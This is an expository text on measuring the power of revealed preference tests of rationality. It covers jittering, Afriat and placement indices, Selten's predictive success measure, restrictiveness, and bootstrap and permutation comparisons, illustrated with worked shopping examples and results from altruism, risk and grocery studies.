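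The jittering index measures how much noise can be added to a passing record before it starts to fail. A computer shifts each of a subject's choices along its budget line by a random distance, drawn from a normal distribution cut off at the ends of the line. It repeats this many times and finds the smallest standard deviation, $\sigma$, at which 5% of the shifted records violate GARP. A small $\sigma$ means the subject was close to failing. When the shifts are very large, the choices are spread evenly over the budget lines, and the simulation becomes Bronars's Method 1.

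What counts as small depends on how noisy the choices already are. If a typical slip is about as large as the shift needed to cause a violation, then a subject without stable preferences would probably have been caught. Andreoni and colleagues make the comparison with an F-test, the standard test of whether one variance is larger than another. This divides $\sigma$ by the square root of a critical value $c$:

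$$\sigma^* = \sigma / \sqrt{c}.$$

With eight budgets and two goods, $c$ is about 3.4 at the 5% level, so $\sigma^*$ is a little over half of $\sigma$. If the natural noise is at least $\sigma^*$, the test counts as powerful enough for that subject.

Nobody observes the natural noise directly, but the altruism data give some indication of its size. In over 85% of the choices, the numbers of tokens kept and passed were both multiples of 10. If subjects were rounding from what they really preferred, the rounding alone could move a choice by up to 5 tokens. Andreoni and colleagues calculate that this would make the test powerful enough for at least 38% of the subjects who passed. If other sources of error were about as large as rounding, the figure would be about 95%. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on a guess about noise. It is also weakest for the 28% of subjects who always kept everything,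 because they had no need to round.

Small shifts can also remove violations. In the risk experiment, 44% of the real records violated GARP, but only 36% did after very slight jittering. Some subjects had chosen a bundle exactly where two budget lines cross, which produced a violation with a CCEI of 1. A very slight shift often removed that violation.

**The Afriat power index** turns the CCEI around. The CCEI shrinks budgets until the violations disappear, and this index expands them until a violation appears. For a factor $g \geq 1$, count $x^t$ as preferred to $x^s$ if $g \, p^t \cdot x^t \geq p^t \cdot x^s$, and likewise for strict preference. Then

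$$\text{Afriat power index} = \inf \{ g \geq 1 : \text{the choices violate GARP with budgets expanded by } g \}.$$

The shopper again has 10 dollars a week. Apples cost 50 cents and rolls a dollar in week 1, and the prices swap in week 2. The shopper buys 8 apples and 6 rolls in week 1, then 6 apples and 8 rolls in week 2. Each bundle would have cost 11 dollars in the other week, so the choices pass. If both budgets were just over 11 dollars, however, each bundle would have been affordable when the shopper chose the other, so the index is 1.1. A second shopper buys 16 apples and 2 rolls, then 2 apples and 16 rolls. Each bundle would have cost 17 dollars in the other week, so this shopper also passes, with an index of 1.7, and is much further from a contradiction than the first.

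Andreoni and colleagues suggest that a researcher who tolerates a CCEI of 0.95 should also accept a test as sensitive enough if its power index is at most 1.05. They multiply the two scores into an "Afriat confidence index", which is below 1 for most people who fail and above 1 for people who pass comfortably. In the altruism experiment, 82% of subjects fell between 0.95 and 1.05, 2% fell below 0.95, and 16% fell above 1.05, which means they passed a test that was too easy for them. In the risk experiment, the shares were 75%, 15% and 10%.

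The 82% figure does not show that 82% of subjects are maximizers. A random consumer who bought 8 apples and 6 rolls, then 6 apples and 8 rolls, would also score 1.1, and the index does not measure how often that would happen. The index also depends on the single circle that is easiest to complete, so one pair of budget lines that cross near a subject's choices is enough for a good score, even if all the other lines cross far away.

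**The optimal placement index** compares the budgets a subject faced with better ones the researcher could have offered. Given a subject's choice from one budget, some share of the bundles on a second budget line would contradict that choice. This share would be largest if the second budget had the same prices but just enough income for its line to pass through the bundle already chosen. The index is the actual share divided by the largest share.

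Suppose the shopper bought 4 apples and 8 rolls in week 1. With 10 dollars to spend in week 2, buying more than 6⅔ apples would contradict that choice, and a third of the purchases on the week 2 budget line do so. The week 1 bundle costs 8 dollars at week 2 prices. If the shopper had only 8 dollars, the budget line would pass through that bundle, and half of the purchases on it would contradict the first choice. The index is therefore (1/3)/(1/2), or 67%. The index is zero for the shopper who bought 8 apples and 6 rolls in week 1, because that bundle costs 11 dollars at week 2 prices and so no purchase from a 10-dollar budget could contradict it.

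With more than two budgets, the researcher has to combine many such ratios. Averaging over all the other budgets gives the median subject a score below 15% in both experiments, while using only the best-placed budget for each choice gives a median of 55% to 60%. Averaging is a harsh standard, since no single set of budgets can be well placed for every choice. The index also applies to WARP rather than GARP, which makes no difference to pass or fail with two goods but can understate a test's power with more than two. Its value can also be too high for an easy test. Some subjects who kept every token scored 100%, because their corner choices lay exactly where budget lines meet.

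Which experiment was the better test depends on which of the four indices is used. The risk experiment scores higher on Bronars's Method 1, mainly because it had more budgets, and slightly higher on the jittering index. The altruism experiment, whose budget lines crossed where many subjects wanted to choose, scores slightly higher on the average placement index. Andreoni and colleagues recommend the Afriat confidence index for a first look because it is easy to compute, but they consider simulations with jittered or reshuffled choices more informative.

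All of these indices evaluate a test after it has been run. Hammond and Traub instead used each subject's earlier choices to set the later budgets. Their 41 students chose between portfolios of two assets in 16 rounds of up to three stages. If the first two choices in a round were consistent, the computer drew the third budget line through both of them, apart from some rounding of prices. The third choice then had to fall between the first two to satisfy GARP, so when those two were close together, a random choice was very unlikely to pass. Only 49% of the subjects' choices satisfied GARP exactly.

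## Selten's measure of predictive success

The game theorist Reinhard Selten proposed combining the two pass rates by subtracting the random pass rate from the pass rate of real subjects.

### Theories that predict a set of outcomes

*Properties of a measure of predictive success* (Selten, 1991) deals with "area theories", which predict only that an outcome will fall in some set. Suppose the outcome is a number between 0 and 1. A point theory might predict that the average will be 0.5, and a distribution theory that all values are equally likely. An area theory might predict only that the number will lie between 0.3 and 0.6.

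Utility maximization is also an area theory. It predicts only that a shopper's record will be one of those that satisfy GARP, not what the shopper will buy.

An area theory can be right more often just by predicting a larger set. Selten's measure corrects for this. If $r$ is the pass rate (Selten's "hit rate") and $a$ is the random pass rate (the "area"), predictive success is

$$m = r - a.$$

Selten's measure runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when real subjects pass as often as random choosers. Selten and Krischker introduced it in 1983 for bargaining experiments in which players form coalitions. Beatty and Crawford applied it to revealed preference tests in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?* (2011). In these tests, $a$, the pass rate of random choosers, usually comes from Bronars's simulated consumers.

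If 95% of subjects pass a test that 90% of random choosers also pass, the score is 0.05. If 60% of subjects pass a different test that only 5% of random choosers pass, the score is 0.55. The second theory scores much higher, even though many more subjects fail its test, because that test is hard to pass by luck.

### The difference and its two rivals

Selten compared the difference $r-a$ with two other formulas, the ratio $r/a$ and the normalized difference $(r-a)/(1-a)$. The normalized version divides the difference by the highest value it could have reached on that test. Theories A and B in the table below are the two cases just described, and B scores higher than A on all three formulas. When two more theories are added, each formula gives a different theory the highest score.

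| Theory | $r$ | $a$ | $r-a$ | $r/a$ | $(r-a)/(1-a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| B | 60% | 5% | **0.55** | 12 | 0.58 |
| C | 10% | 0.5% | 0.095 | **20** | 0.10 |
| D | 99% | 90% | 0.09 | 1.10 | **0.90** |

Theory C has the best ratio even though it is wrong about nine subjects in ten. The normalized score is best for Theory D, which permits nearly everything.

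Selten (1989), in a discussion paper of the same title, approached this by asking which prediction would give a theorist the highest expected score. Suppose an experiment has five possible outcomes. Real subjects produce them 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time, and random choosers produce each 20% of the time. To maximize the difference, the theorist should predict every outcome that is more common among real subjects than among random choosers. Here those are the first two outcomes, for a score of 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. To maximize the ratio, the theorist should predict only the most common outcome, and would be wrong 60% of the time. To maximize the normalized difference, the theorist should rule out only the rarest outcome.

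The same thing happens with the two experiments from the last section. Relaxing the test from strict GARP to a CCEI of 0.95 lowers the difference from 0.66 to 0.57 in the altruism experiment but raises it from 0.47 to 0.66 in the risk experiment, so by Selten's measure the strict test is better for altruism and the relaxed one is better for risk. Relaxing the test also lowers the ratio in both experiments (from 3.6 to 2.4 and from 6.2 to 4.3) and raises the normalized difference in both (from 0.88 to 0.97 and from 0.52 to 0.83), so anyone who picks a formula after seeing the data can make either test come out better.

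### Why Selten chose the difference

*The Predictive Success of Theories of Strategic Thinking* (Rojo Arjona, Fragiadakis and Kovaliukaite, 2019) sets out the three axioms from which Selten argues for subtraction. Monotonicity requires the score to rise with the pass rate and fall as the random pass rate rises. Equivalence requires the same score for two useless theories, one that permits nothing and is never right ($r = a = 0$) and one that permits everything and is always right ($r = a = 1$). Aggregability requires the score for two pooled experiments to be the average of their separate scores, weighted by the number of subjects.

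Only the difference satisfies all three, apart from changes of scale such as doubling every score or adding a constant. The reason is short. A score that always averages in this way must be linear in both rates:

$$p(r,a) = c_0 + c_1 r + c_2 a.$$

The equivalence axiom implies $c_0 = c_0 + c_1 + c_2$, so $c_2 = -c_1$. Monotonicity makes $c_1$ positive. The measure is therefore $c_0 + c_1(r-a)$.

The rival measures have trouble with the equivalence axiom because the ratio is undefined at $r = a = 0$ and the normalized difference is undefined at $r = a = 1$. Even if we assigned values at those points, both measures would still fail aggregability. Suppose theories A and B in the table are one theory tested in two experiments of equal size. The pooled pass rates are 77.5% for subjects and 47.5% for random choosers. The pooled difference is 0.30, which is the average of the separate differences,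 0.05 and 0.55. The pooled ratio is 1.6, but the separate ratios average 6.5.

This result depends mostly on aggregability, which is required for convenience. Selten also proved a version without it, using continuity and an axiom about weighing drawbacks against benefits. That version determines only how theories rank, which is again by $r - a$.

The axioms don't make the other formulas meaningless, though. Imagine that a share $q$ of subjects are error-free maximizers and everybody else chooses at random. The pass rate is then $r = q + (1-q)a$, and solving for $q$ gives

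$$q = \frac{r-a}{1-a}, \qquad r - a = q\,(1-a).$$

Under this crude assumption, the normalized difference is the share of maximizers, and Selten's measure is that share multiplied by the test's power. Theory A's score of 0.05 is compatible with half the subjects being maximizers. The score is low because the test's power was only 10%. Selten's measure is the right one for judging how well a theory did on a test, taking the test's difficulty into account. Estimating how many people are maximizers requires the normalized difference, and the estimate will be very uncertain if the power is low.

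### Averaging over decisions

Aggregability can also mislead, because a theory can score well on average across decisions even if no subject follows it on all of them. Rojo Arjona and colleagues imagine subjects who twice choose a whole number from 1 to 10, and a theory that predicts 6 the first time and 3 the second. Half the subjects choose 6 and then something other than 3, and the other half choose something other than 6 and then 3. On each decision, half the subjects match the prediction and a random chooser would match it a tenth of the time, so the theory's average score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. But no subject matches both predictions, and a random chooser would do so a hundredth of the time, so the theory's score on whole records is 0 − 0.01 = −0.01.

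Studies of play in games have often averaged in this way. Revealed preference tests avoid the problem because GARP applies to a subject's whole record. Rojo Arjona and colleagues also used whole records to test theories of how many steps ahead people reason about an opponent. When they allowed losses of up to 10%, the most general such theory fitted 35% of subjects and 0.18% of random choosers. Its predictive success is therefore about 0.35, nearly the same as its pass rate.

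### A score for each person

Selten's measure describes a group, because a pass rate needs many subjects. Dean and Martin (2011), in *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data*, apply the same subtraction to one household at a time. They replace passing or failing with a consistency index, and they call the result the Selten-Bronars score. With the CCEI as the index, it is

$$\text{score}_i = \text{CCEI}_i - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \text{CCEI}_{i,s}^{\text{random}},$$

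where the sum runs over $S$ simulated records of random choices on the budgets that person $i$ faced. Suppose one person has a CCEI of 0.95 on budgets where random choices average 0.93, and another has 0.90 where they average 0.75. The first person scores 0.02 and the second 0.15. The first could not have scored more than 0.07 even with perfect consistency, so a low score may only mean that the budgets were undemanding.

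Dean and Martin computed such scores for several indices, but mainly used one of their own. It assigns each revealed preference a dollar amount, which is how much cheaper the rejected bundle was than the chosen one. The index is the smallest total amount that must be deleted to remove every contradiction, divided by total spending. The apple shopper's contradiction disappears if one deletes the week 2 comparison, where the rejected bundle was 2 dollars cheaper. The shopper spent 20 dollars in total, so the index is 10%. On this index, a lower number means more consistent choices.

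They applied it to two years of grocery purchases by 977 households in Denver. The average index was 0.16%, which looks close to perfect. Subtracting the 0.45% average for random choices on the same budgets gives an average score of only −0.29%. A typical household was more consistent than 73% of the 50 sets of random choices generated for its budgets. This percentile usefully supplements the score, which ignores how widely the random results spread.

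Households in different income groups differed significantly on the raw index, but not on the adjusted score. The apparent effect of income on rationality seems to have come from the budgets, which gave some groups more chances than others to contradict themselves.

### How precise is the score?

With 40 subjects, a predictive success of 0.10 could easily be due to chance. *Statistical inference for measures of predictive success* (Demuynck, 2015) gives confidence intervals for the measure by treating each subject's whole record as a random draw from a population of possible records.

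Let $I_i$ be 1 if subject $i$ passes and 0 otherwise, and let $\rho_i$ be the random pass rate on that subject's budgets. The pass rate $r$ is the average of the $I_i$, and $a$ is the average of the $\rho_i$. Selten's measure is therefore the average of $d_i = I_i - \rho_i$. By the central limit theorem, an average of many independent draws is approximately normally distributed, so a 95% confidence interval is

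$$m \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - m)^2.$$

If all subjects face the same budgets, $\rho_i$ is the same for everyone and $v$ is $r(1-r)$. For the altruism experiment, with 142 subjects and a strict pass rate of 91%, the interval around 0.66 runs from about 0.61 to 0.71. This calculation assumes the simulated random pass rate is exact, which is reasonable if the simulation is large enough.

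The other two formulas are not simple averages. Demuynck handles them with the delta method, which replaces a curved function by its tangent near the estimate. In the variance formula, $d_i$ becomes

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial r} I_i + \frac{\partial p}{\partial a}\rho_i,$$

and $m$ becomes the average of these terms. For the ratio, the derivatives are $1/a$ and $-r/a^2$, which are huge when $a$ is tiny. Ratios for very demanding tests are therefore very imprecise, and in Demuynck's Spanish household data the model with the highest ratio also had by far the widest interval. The method can also compare two theories on the same subjects, provided it takes into account that people who pass one test may be more likely to pass the other.

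These intervals are too narrow in small samples. Demuynck simulated experiments in which every subject chose at random, so the true score was zero. The 95% interval should have excluded zero 5% of the time, but it did so 18% of the time with 10 subjects, 9% with 25, 7% with 100, and 5% with 250. Part of the problem is that the formula uses $r(1-r)$, which is zero if all ten subjects fail on shared budgets. The interval then shrinks to a single point, even though ten subjects are too few to establish the pass rate exactly.

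### No model of error

A confidence interval accounts for chance in who took part but not for participants' mistakes, since a record is counted only as inside or outside the predicted set. Hey (1998), in *An Application of Seltens Measure of Predictive Success*, encountered this problem when comparing theories of risky choice, using one experiment with 15 pairwise choices and another in which subjects ranked 11 gambles. Hey's follow-up, *A Further Investigation of Selten's Measure of Predictive Success*, contrasts deterministic measures like Selten's with stochastic ones such as the maximized likelihood, which measure how probable the observed answers are under a theory plus some noise.

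Suppose a theory fixes the answer to each of 15 questions, and everyone follows it but slips 5% of the time. Only $0.95^{15}$, or 46%, of them will have a perfect record, so a theory that is right about everybody scores 0.46. The measure also treats a person with one slip the same as a person who got half the answers wrong. A likelihood would separate them easily, since a record with one particular slip is about 800 times as probable from someone who follows the theory with a 5% slip rate as from a coin flipper.

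But a likelihood requires an assumption about how people make mistakes, and Rojo Arjona and colleagues object to this. A single unpredicted choice makes the likelihood zero unless the model includes noise, and adding noise means testing the theory and the noise assumption together, so a bad result could come from a flaw in either. They propose instead forgiving errors up to a stated cost, as the CCEI does, and recomputing the random pass rate for the relaxed test. This needs no error distribution, though the researcher still has to choose how much to forgive.

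### Restrictiveness

Counting only exact fits can also mislead about how much a theory rules out. In *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang consider data consisting of two numbers between 0 and 1, which can be drawn as a point in a square. One model permits every point where the second number is larger than the first. Another divides the square into a fine checkerboard and permits only the black cells. Each permits half the square, so Selten's area is 0.5 for both. But every point in the square lies close to a black cell, so the checkerboard model can fit any data almost exactly.

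Their measure, restrictiveness, therefore asks how far a model is from fitting synthetic data, instead of how often it fits exactly. A computer draws a random data pattern $f$ from a set of eligible patterns, finds the version of the model that comes closest, and records the remaining distance $d$. It then divides the average distance by that of a simple baseline prediction:

$$\text{restrictiveness} = \frac{E\left[\,\min_{\theta} d(f_\theta, f)\,\right]}{E\left[\,d(f_{\text{base}}, f)\,\right]}.$$

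Here $f_\theta$ is the model's prediction with parameters $\theta$. If the baseline is a special case of the model, the result lies between 0 (the model can fit anything) and 1 (it fits random data no better than the baseline). In the example, the first model scores 0.30 and the checkerboard 0.02. If $d$ were simply 0 for an exact fit and 1 otherwise, the numerator would be the power of the test, which is one minus Selten's area.

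Fudenberg and colleagues pair restrictiveness with completeness, which measures a model's fit to real data as the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that it achieves. They don't subtract one from the other or otherwise combine them, because they regard the trade-off as partly a matter of taste. They reject a model only if another is both more restrictive and more complete.

The main application uses 25 gambles, each with two possible prizes. For each gamble, 179 subjects reported the sure payment they considered equally good. The baseline predicts that this payment equals the gamble's average payoff. Synthetic data were eligible only if each sure payment lay between the gamble's two prizes and was higher for a gamble that was plainly better.

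| Model | Free parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 95% |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 27% |

Cumulative prospect theory allows people to distort probabilities and to value each extra dollar less than the last. It fits the real data almost perfectly, leaving just 5% of the avoidable error. It would also have fit most sensible synthetic data quite well, leaving 28% of the baseline's error on average, so flexibility explains some of its success but not all. Disappointment aversion, which assumes people especially dislike results worse than the sure amount they would accept in place of the gamble, left 73% of the avoidable error on real data and 47% on synthetic data. A version of prospect theory with one free parameter, for how strongly people distort probabilities, was both more restrictive and more complete than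 disappointment aversion.

A model's number of parameters is a poor guide to its flexibility. A regression with eight predictors for the take-up of small loans in 43 Indian villages had a restrictiveness of 0.81, far above that of three-parameter prospect theory. Restrictiveness also depends on the questions, much as a GARP test's power depends on the budgets. Prospect theory's restrictiveness rises to 0.57 for a set of gambles with three possible prizes and 0.83 for a set with six.

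Even the 0.28 depends on the particular 25 gambles. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Model Restrictiveness in Functional and Structural Settings*, extend the measure to all two-prize gambles at once. Each synthetic subject is now a function that assigns a sure payment to every gamble. They draw 2,000 of these functions from a Gaussian process, a standard way of generating random smooth curves, adjusted so that better gambles always get higher values. Prospect theory's restrictiveness doubles to 0.56, which makes it look much less flexible, and that of disappointment aversion rises to 0.67. The order stays the same.

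The extension also covers models in which the outcome affects some of the explanatory variables, as when cereal makers set prices in response to demand. The standard logit model of brand choice has a restrictiveness of 0.15 if prices are treated as given, and 0.76 if the model must also satisfy the extra conditions that economists use to separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price.

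All these figures depend on the measure of distance. Ellis and Neff showed in 2025 that for yes-or-no predictions over an infinite range of cases, a distance based on correlation makes every model with a finite VC dimension look fully restrictive. Fudenberg, Gao and You reply that the problem is their choice of distance, which amounts to counting wrong predictions. They argue that researchers should choose a distance that reflects the errors they care about.

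## Choosing the random behavior to compare with

Most of the random pass rates so far assume Becker's consumer, who is equally likely to pick any point on the budget line. Real people don't choose like that, whether or not they are rational. Hjertstrand notes that several economists have therefore criticized uniform choice as too naive to be an interesting alternative to maximization. Hal Varian, one of these critics, also pointed out that few other alternatives can be applied to the same data. The data contain prices and purchases but nothing about a shopper's moods or methods of choosing, and most of the proposed replacements for uniform choice start from the purchases.

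### Random subjects made from real choices

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, the original report of the altruism experiment, worried that subjects might choose only at the ends of the budget lines. Such choices would reveal little about the subjects' rationality, even if the test had high Bronars power. So Andreoni and Miller built 50,000 synthetic subjects, giving each one, on every budget, a random draw from the choices real subjects had made on that budget. This resampling, called a bootstrap, produces subjects whose choices are all real but aren't connected by any one person's preferences.

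Andreoni and colleagues illustrate the effect with two subjects and two budgets on which uniform choices violate GARP about 12% of the time. It also occurs with the apple and roll prices used earlier, where uniform choices violate GARP 11% of the time. Suppose one shopper likes rolls and buys 4 apples and 8 rolls in week 1, then 2 apples and 16 rolls in week 2. Another likes apples and buys 16 apples and 2 rolls in week 1, then 8 apples and 4 rolls in week 2. Both pass, but a synthetic shopper can get the roll lover's week 1 choice and the apple lover's week 2 choice. Those two choices contradict each other because each bundle would have cost only 8 dollars in the other week. One synthetic shopper in four gets this combination, so the bootstrap violation rate is 25%.

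Now suppose that both shoppers buy mostly apples in week 1, when apples are cheap. Neither week 1 bundle was affordable in week 2, so no combination of their choices can violate GARP, and the bootstrap violation rate is 0%. An error-free optimizer is therefore 1.33 times as likely to pass as a synthetic shopper in the first case and equally likely in the second, even though the budgets are identical.

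The 25% is also the most that two budgets can give when every real subject passes. A violation requires a choice from the inner part of each line. If a share $p$ of subjects chose from the inner part of the first line and a share $q$ from the inner part of the second, and nobody did both because everyone passed, then $p + q \leq 1$, so $pq \leq 1/4$.

Tests without prices have the same problem. Boccardi (2017), in *What Can Be Learned from Behavior?*, considers someone who picks one option from {a, b, c} and then one from {a, c}. Random picks contradict each other a third of the time. But if the person picks b first, either second pick is consistent with that choice, so the test has no power for that person. If the person picks a or c first, the power is 1/2.

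In the altruism experiment, the bootstrap made little difference on the eight budgets. Andreoni and Miller found that 76.4% of the synthetic subjects violated GARP, compared with 78.1% of uniform choosers. The difference was larger on the 11 budgets that a smaller group faced, where 85.7% of synthetic subjects and 94.7% of uniform choosers violated GARP.

Many of the bootstrap violations are only ties. On one budget, subjects divided 40 tokens worth 30 cents each to themselves and 10 cents each to the other person. On another, the values were reversed. People who split the money equally end up with 3 dollars each on both budgets, at the point where the two budget lines cross. A synthetic subject who splits equally on the first budget and keeps everything on the second violates GARP, but only through a tie that leaves the CCEI at 1. When Andreoni and colleagues repeated the bootstrap, 77%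 of synthetic subjects violated GARP, but only 34% had a CCEI noticeably below 1, compared with 72% of uniform choosers. If a researcher forgives these ties, 66% of synthetic subjects pass, compared with 28% of uniform choosers, so the test is much weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

### Keeping a person's tastes together

The bootstrap can also make a test look too powerful. The synthetic shopper in the first example fails because half of its record comes from someone who loves rolls and half from someone who loves apples. Andreoni and colleagues respond to this broader version of Aizcorbe's complaint with a weighted bootstrap.

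To build a synthetic version of person $i$, the computer takes one budget $t$ at a time and replaces $i$'s choice there with the choice of some person $j$. It favors people who resemble $i$ on all the other budgets. If $D_{ij}$ is the distance between their choices on those budgets, adjusted for how widely choices vary, then

$$P(i \text{ receives } j\text{'s choice on budget } t) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{D_{ij}^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

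The researcher sets the bandwidth $h$. When $h$ is large, everyone's choices are about equally likely to be copied, and the method becomes the simple bootstrap. When $h$ is small, the synthetic subject copies only the real subject and others who are very similar. The table gives the share of subjects who violate GARP.

| Comparison behavior | Altruism | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice | 75% | 91% |
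| Simple bootstrap | 77% | 75% |
| Weighted, $h = 10$ | 73% | 66% |
| Weighted, $h = 5$ | 64% | 61% |
| Weighted, $h = 1$ | 36% | 49% |
| Weighted, $h = 0.1$ | 15% | 44% |
| Real subjects | 9% | 44% |

The risk experiment has a clear lead under uniform choice but not under the simple bootstrap. In the altruism experiment, an error-free optimizer is 4 times as likely to pass as a uniform chooser, but only 1.6 times as likely as a synthetic subject with $h = 1$.

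A small bandwidth is more realistic, but that alone is not a good reason to prefer it. As $h$ shrinks, the synthetic subjects turn into the real ones, so their pass rate approaches the real pass rate and Selten's predictive success approaches zero, no matter how rational the subjects are. If the subjects are maximizers, a synthetic subject assembled from the choices of very similar subjects will be close to a maximizer too. A low violation rate among synthetic subjects could then mean either that the budgets were undemanding or that the choices were consistent because they came from consistent subjects. Andreoni and colleagues see no clear way to define the best bandwidth and suggest reporting power over a range of bandwidths.

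Both bootstraps also require data from many people who faced the same budgets. Such data are normal in a laboratory but rare in shopping records, where households have different incomes and shop at different times. One workaround, which Andreoni and colleagues credit to Dean and Martin, is to resample spending shares instead of bundles, since a share can be applied to any budget.

### Partly random spenders

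Hjertstrand starts from one person's record and makes only part of the spending random. If the person spent a share $w_k$ of the budget on good $k$, the simulated share is

$$(1-\lambda)\,w_k + \lambda\,w_k^{U},$$

where $w_k^U$ is the share that Becker's uniform consumer would spend. At $\lambda = 0$ the simulation reproduces the real record, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is Bronars's Method 1. In between, $\lambda$ is the fraction of the money that the person allocates at random, so a researcher can plot power against $\lambda$ and see how much randomness the test would catch.

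In the altruism experiment, the test would often fail to detect random spending. Hjertstrand simulated the 129 subjects who had passed it on the eight budgets. When 20% of the spending was random, the test's power was essentially zero for most of them. The average power was 28% when half the spending was random, 47% when 70% was random and 74% when all of it was. A subject who spent half the money at random would therefore usually still pass.

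The test was far more sensitive in the other giving experiment, which had 50 decisions per subject, even with budgets again shrunk by each subject's own CCEI. Average power was 41% when 10% of the spending was random. When half was random, average power was 80%, and power for the median subject was 99%.

These simulated shares get closer to an even split as $\lambda$ grows, because the uniform consumer spends equally on all goods on average. Hjertstrand therefore also tried random shares whose average equals the person's actual shares. When all the spending was random, this lowered the average power on the eight budgets from 74% to 37%, and a quarter of the subjects had a power of zero. On 11 budgets, the average power fell from 94% to 27%, and at least half the subjects had a power of zero.

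Some of those zeros follow from the method. The variance of the centered share is proportional to $w_k(1-w_k)$, which is zero for someone who always keeps everything. The "random" version of that person also keeps everything, and so can never fail the test. Hjertstrand does not recommend a particular $\lambda$, so readers must decide how much random spending is a lot. The curves show that a power of 74% does not apply to every kind of sloppy chooser, though they don't settle which comparison is right.

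### Reshuffling one person's choices

Cherchye and colleagues don't have to choose a distribution of random behavior. They use only one person's record, and their null hypothesis is that the person's choices are unrelated to the prices.

One way to model a random consumer is to describe each purchase by the proportions in which the person buys the goods. These proportions are called a ray, because all bundles with the same proportions lie on a straight line from the origin. For quantities $q_k$, the ray is $r_k = q_k / \sum_j q_j$. On each occasion, the consumer draws a ray from a fixed distribution, independently of prices and income, and buys as much as the budget allows in those proportions. Any distribution of rays is allowed.

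If that is how the person chose, then any pairing of the person's rays with the budgets was as likely as the one that occurred. The test uses this fact:

1. Compute the CCEI of the real record of $T$ choices.
2. Keep the budgets in place and reshuffle the rays among them. On a budget with prices $p$ and total spending $m$, ray $r$ becomes the bundle $q_k = m\,r_k/(p \cdot r)$.
3. Compute the CCEI of the reshuffled record.
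4. Repeat for all $T!$ orders, or for a large random sample of them.
5. The p-value is the share of orders whose CCEI is at least as high as the real one. Reject random choice at the 5% level if this share is 5% or less.

The shopper who buys 16 apples and 2 rolls when apples are cheap, then 2 apples and 16 rolls when rolls are cheap, has a CCEI of 1. Swapping the two rays makes the shopper buy about 1 apple and 9 rolls when apples are cheap, and the reverse when rolls are cheap. Each of these bundles would have cost only 5.88 dollars in the other week, so the CCEI falls to 0.59. The real order has the higher CCEI because the shopper bought more of whatever was cheap. But two choices have only two orders, so the p-value cannot be below 1/2. A p-value below 5% is possible only with at least four choices, which have 24 orders.

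Cherchye and colleagues give an example with nine choices and a CCEI of 0.984. Of the 362,880 possible orders, 2.49% score at least as high, which gives a p-value of 0.0249. The test therefore rejects random choice at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, even though 0.984 would satisfy almost any fixed cutoff.

In effect, each person gets their own CCEI cutoff, the score that only 5% of their reshuffled records would reach. This replaces fixed cutoffs such as 0.90, which came from the scores of simulated consumers who chose uniformly at random in one experiment. A random consumer of this kind has at most a 5% chance of reaching their own cutoff, however few choices they make.

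Detecting a maximizer takes more data. Cherchye and colleagues prove that the test will almost certainly detect an approximate maximizer given enough choices and enough price variation. They simulated records that satisfied GARP at an efficiency of 0.95. With two goods, the test rejected random choice at the 5% level 8% of the time with eight choices, 44% with 10 and 90% with 14. More goods also help, and with eight goods, eight choices were enough to reject random choice 82% of the time.

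They then applied the test to the giving experiment with 50 decisions. In that experiment, the 76 subjects already mentioned divided money with one other person. Another 65 could give to either of two people, so their choices involved three goods (money for themselves and for each of the other two).

The second application used supermarket records from 494 households, with each household's records grouped into at most 26 four-week periods. The table shows the share of people for whom the test rejected random choice.

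| Significance level | Giving, two goods | Giving, three goods | Groceries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 94% | 40% |
| 5% | 82% | 92% | 30% |
| 1% | 72% | 83% | 10% |

The grocery households had a median CCEI of 0.97, so more than half would pass at a cutoff of 0.95. Yet at the 5% level, the test could not distinguish 70% of households from people whose purchases ignore prices. This doesn't show that those households shop at random. Supermarket prices averaged over four weeks probably vary too little for most reshuffled records to score badly. Cherchye and colleagues attribute the result to the theory, which allows so many kinds of behavior that behavior consistent with it is often hard to distinguish from random behavior.

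They tested that explanation with a stricter theory, quasi-linear utility, in which the value of the groceries is added to the money left for other things. The households' choices fitted this theory less well, with a median CCEI of 0.84. But the test now rejected random choice for 39% of households at the 5% level and 24% at the 1% level, because the reshuffled records fitted even worse. So a score of 0.84 on a stricter theory can be better evidence against random choice than 0.97 on a looser one.

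Some perfectly consistent people can never pass this test. If someone always buys two goods in the same proportions, reshuffling never changes the CCEI, so the p-value is 1. In the altruism experiment, 40 of the 176 subjects always kept everything and 25 always split the money equally, so the test could not have rejected random choice for any of these 65 people, however many budgets they faced. Cherchye and colleagues exclude fixed proportions from their definition of an approximate maximizer. They also describe a household that is a random consumer even though both of its members have stable preferences. Ann always buys two units of cereal for each unit of milk, Bob does the opposite, and a coin flip decides which of them does the shopping.

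### Simple rules that always pass

All the comparison behaviors so far involve some randomness. A chooser can also follow a fixed rule without weighing the options, and some of these rules pass the rationality tests every time.

Consider a shopper who puts half the weekly money in an envelope for apples and half in an envelope for rolls, and spends both. A maximizer with Cobb-Douglas preferences would spend the same fixed shares, as Peck noted. To see why, let the utility of $x$ apples and $y$ rolls be $\alpha \ln x + (1-\alpha)\ln y$. At the best affordable bundle, the last dollar spent on each good must add the same utility:

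$$\frac{\alpha}{p_x x} = \frac{1-\alpha}{p_y y}.$$

This maximizer therefore spends $p_x x$ and $p_y y$ in the ratio $\alpha$ to $1-\alpha$ at any prices. The envelope shopper buys the same bundle as this maximizer on every budget, so it never violates GARP. If this shopper is the comparison behavior, the test has zero power and the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1, even on 50 budgets that almost every uniform chooser would fail.

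The permutation test doesn't solve this problem. With 10 dollars, the envelope shopper buys 10 apples and 5 rolls when apples are cheap, then 5 apples and 10 rolls when rolls are cheap. Swapping the rays gives 4 apples and 8 rolls, then 8 apples and 4 rolls, with a CCEI of 0.8. Given enough budgets, the test will reject random choice and classify the shopper as an approximate maximizer. Cherchye and colleagues mention the option of reshuffling budget shares instead of rays. But the envelope shopper's shares never change, so the p-value would be 1 and the test would not reject random choice.

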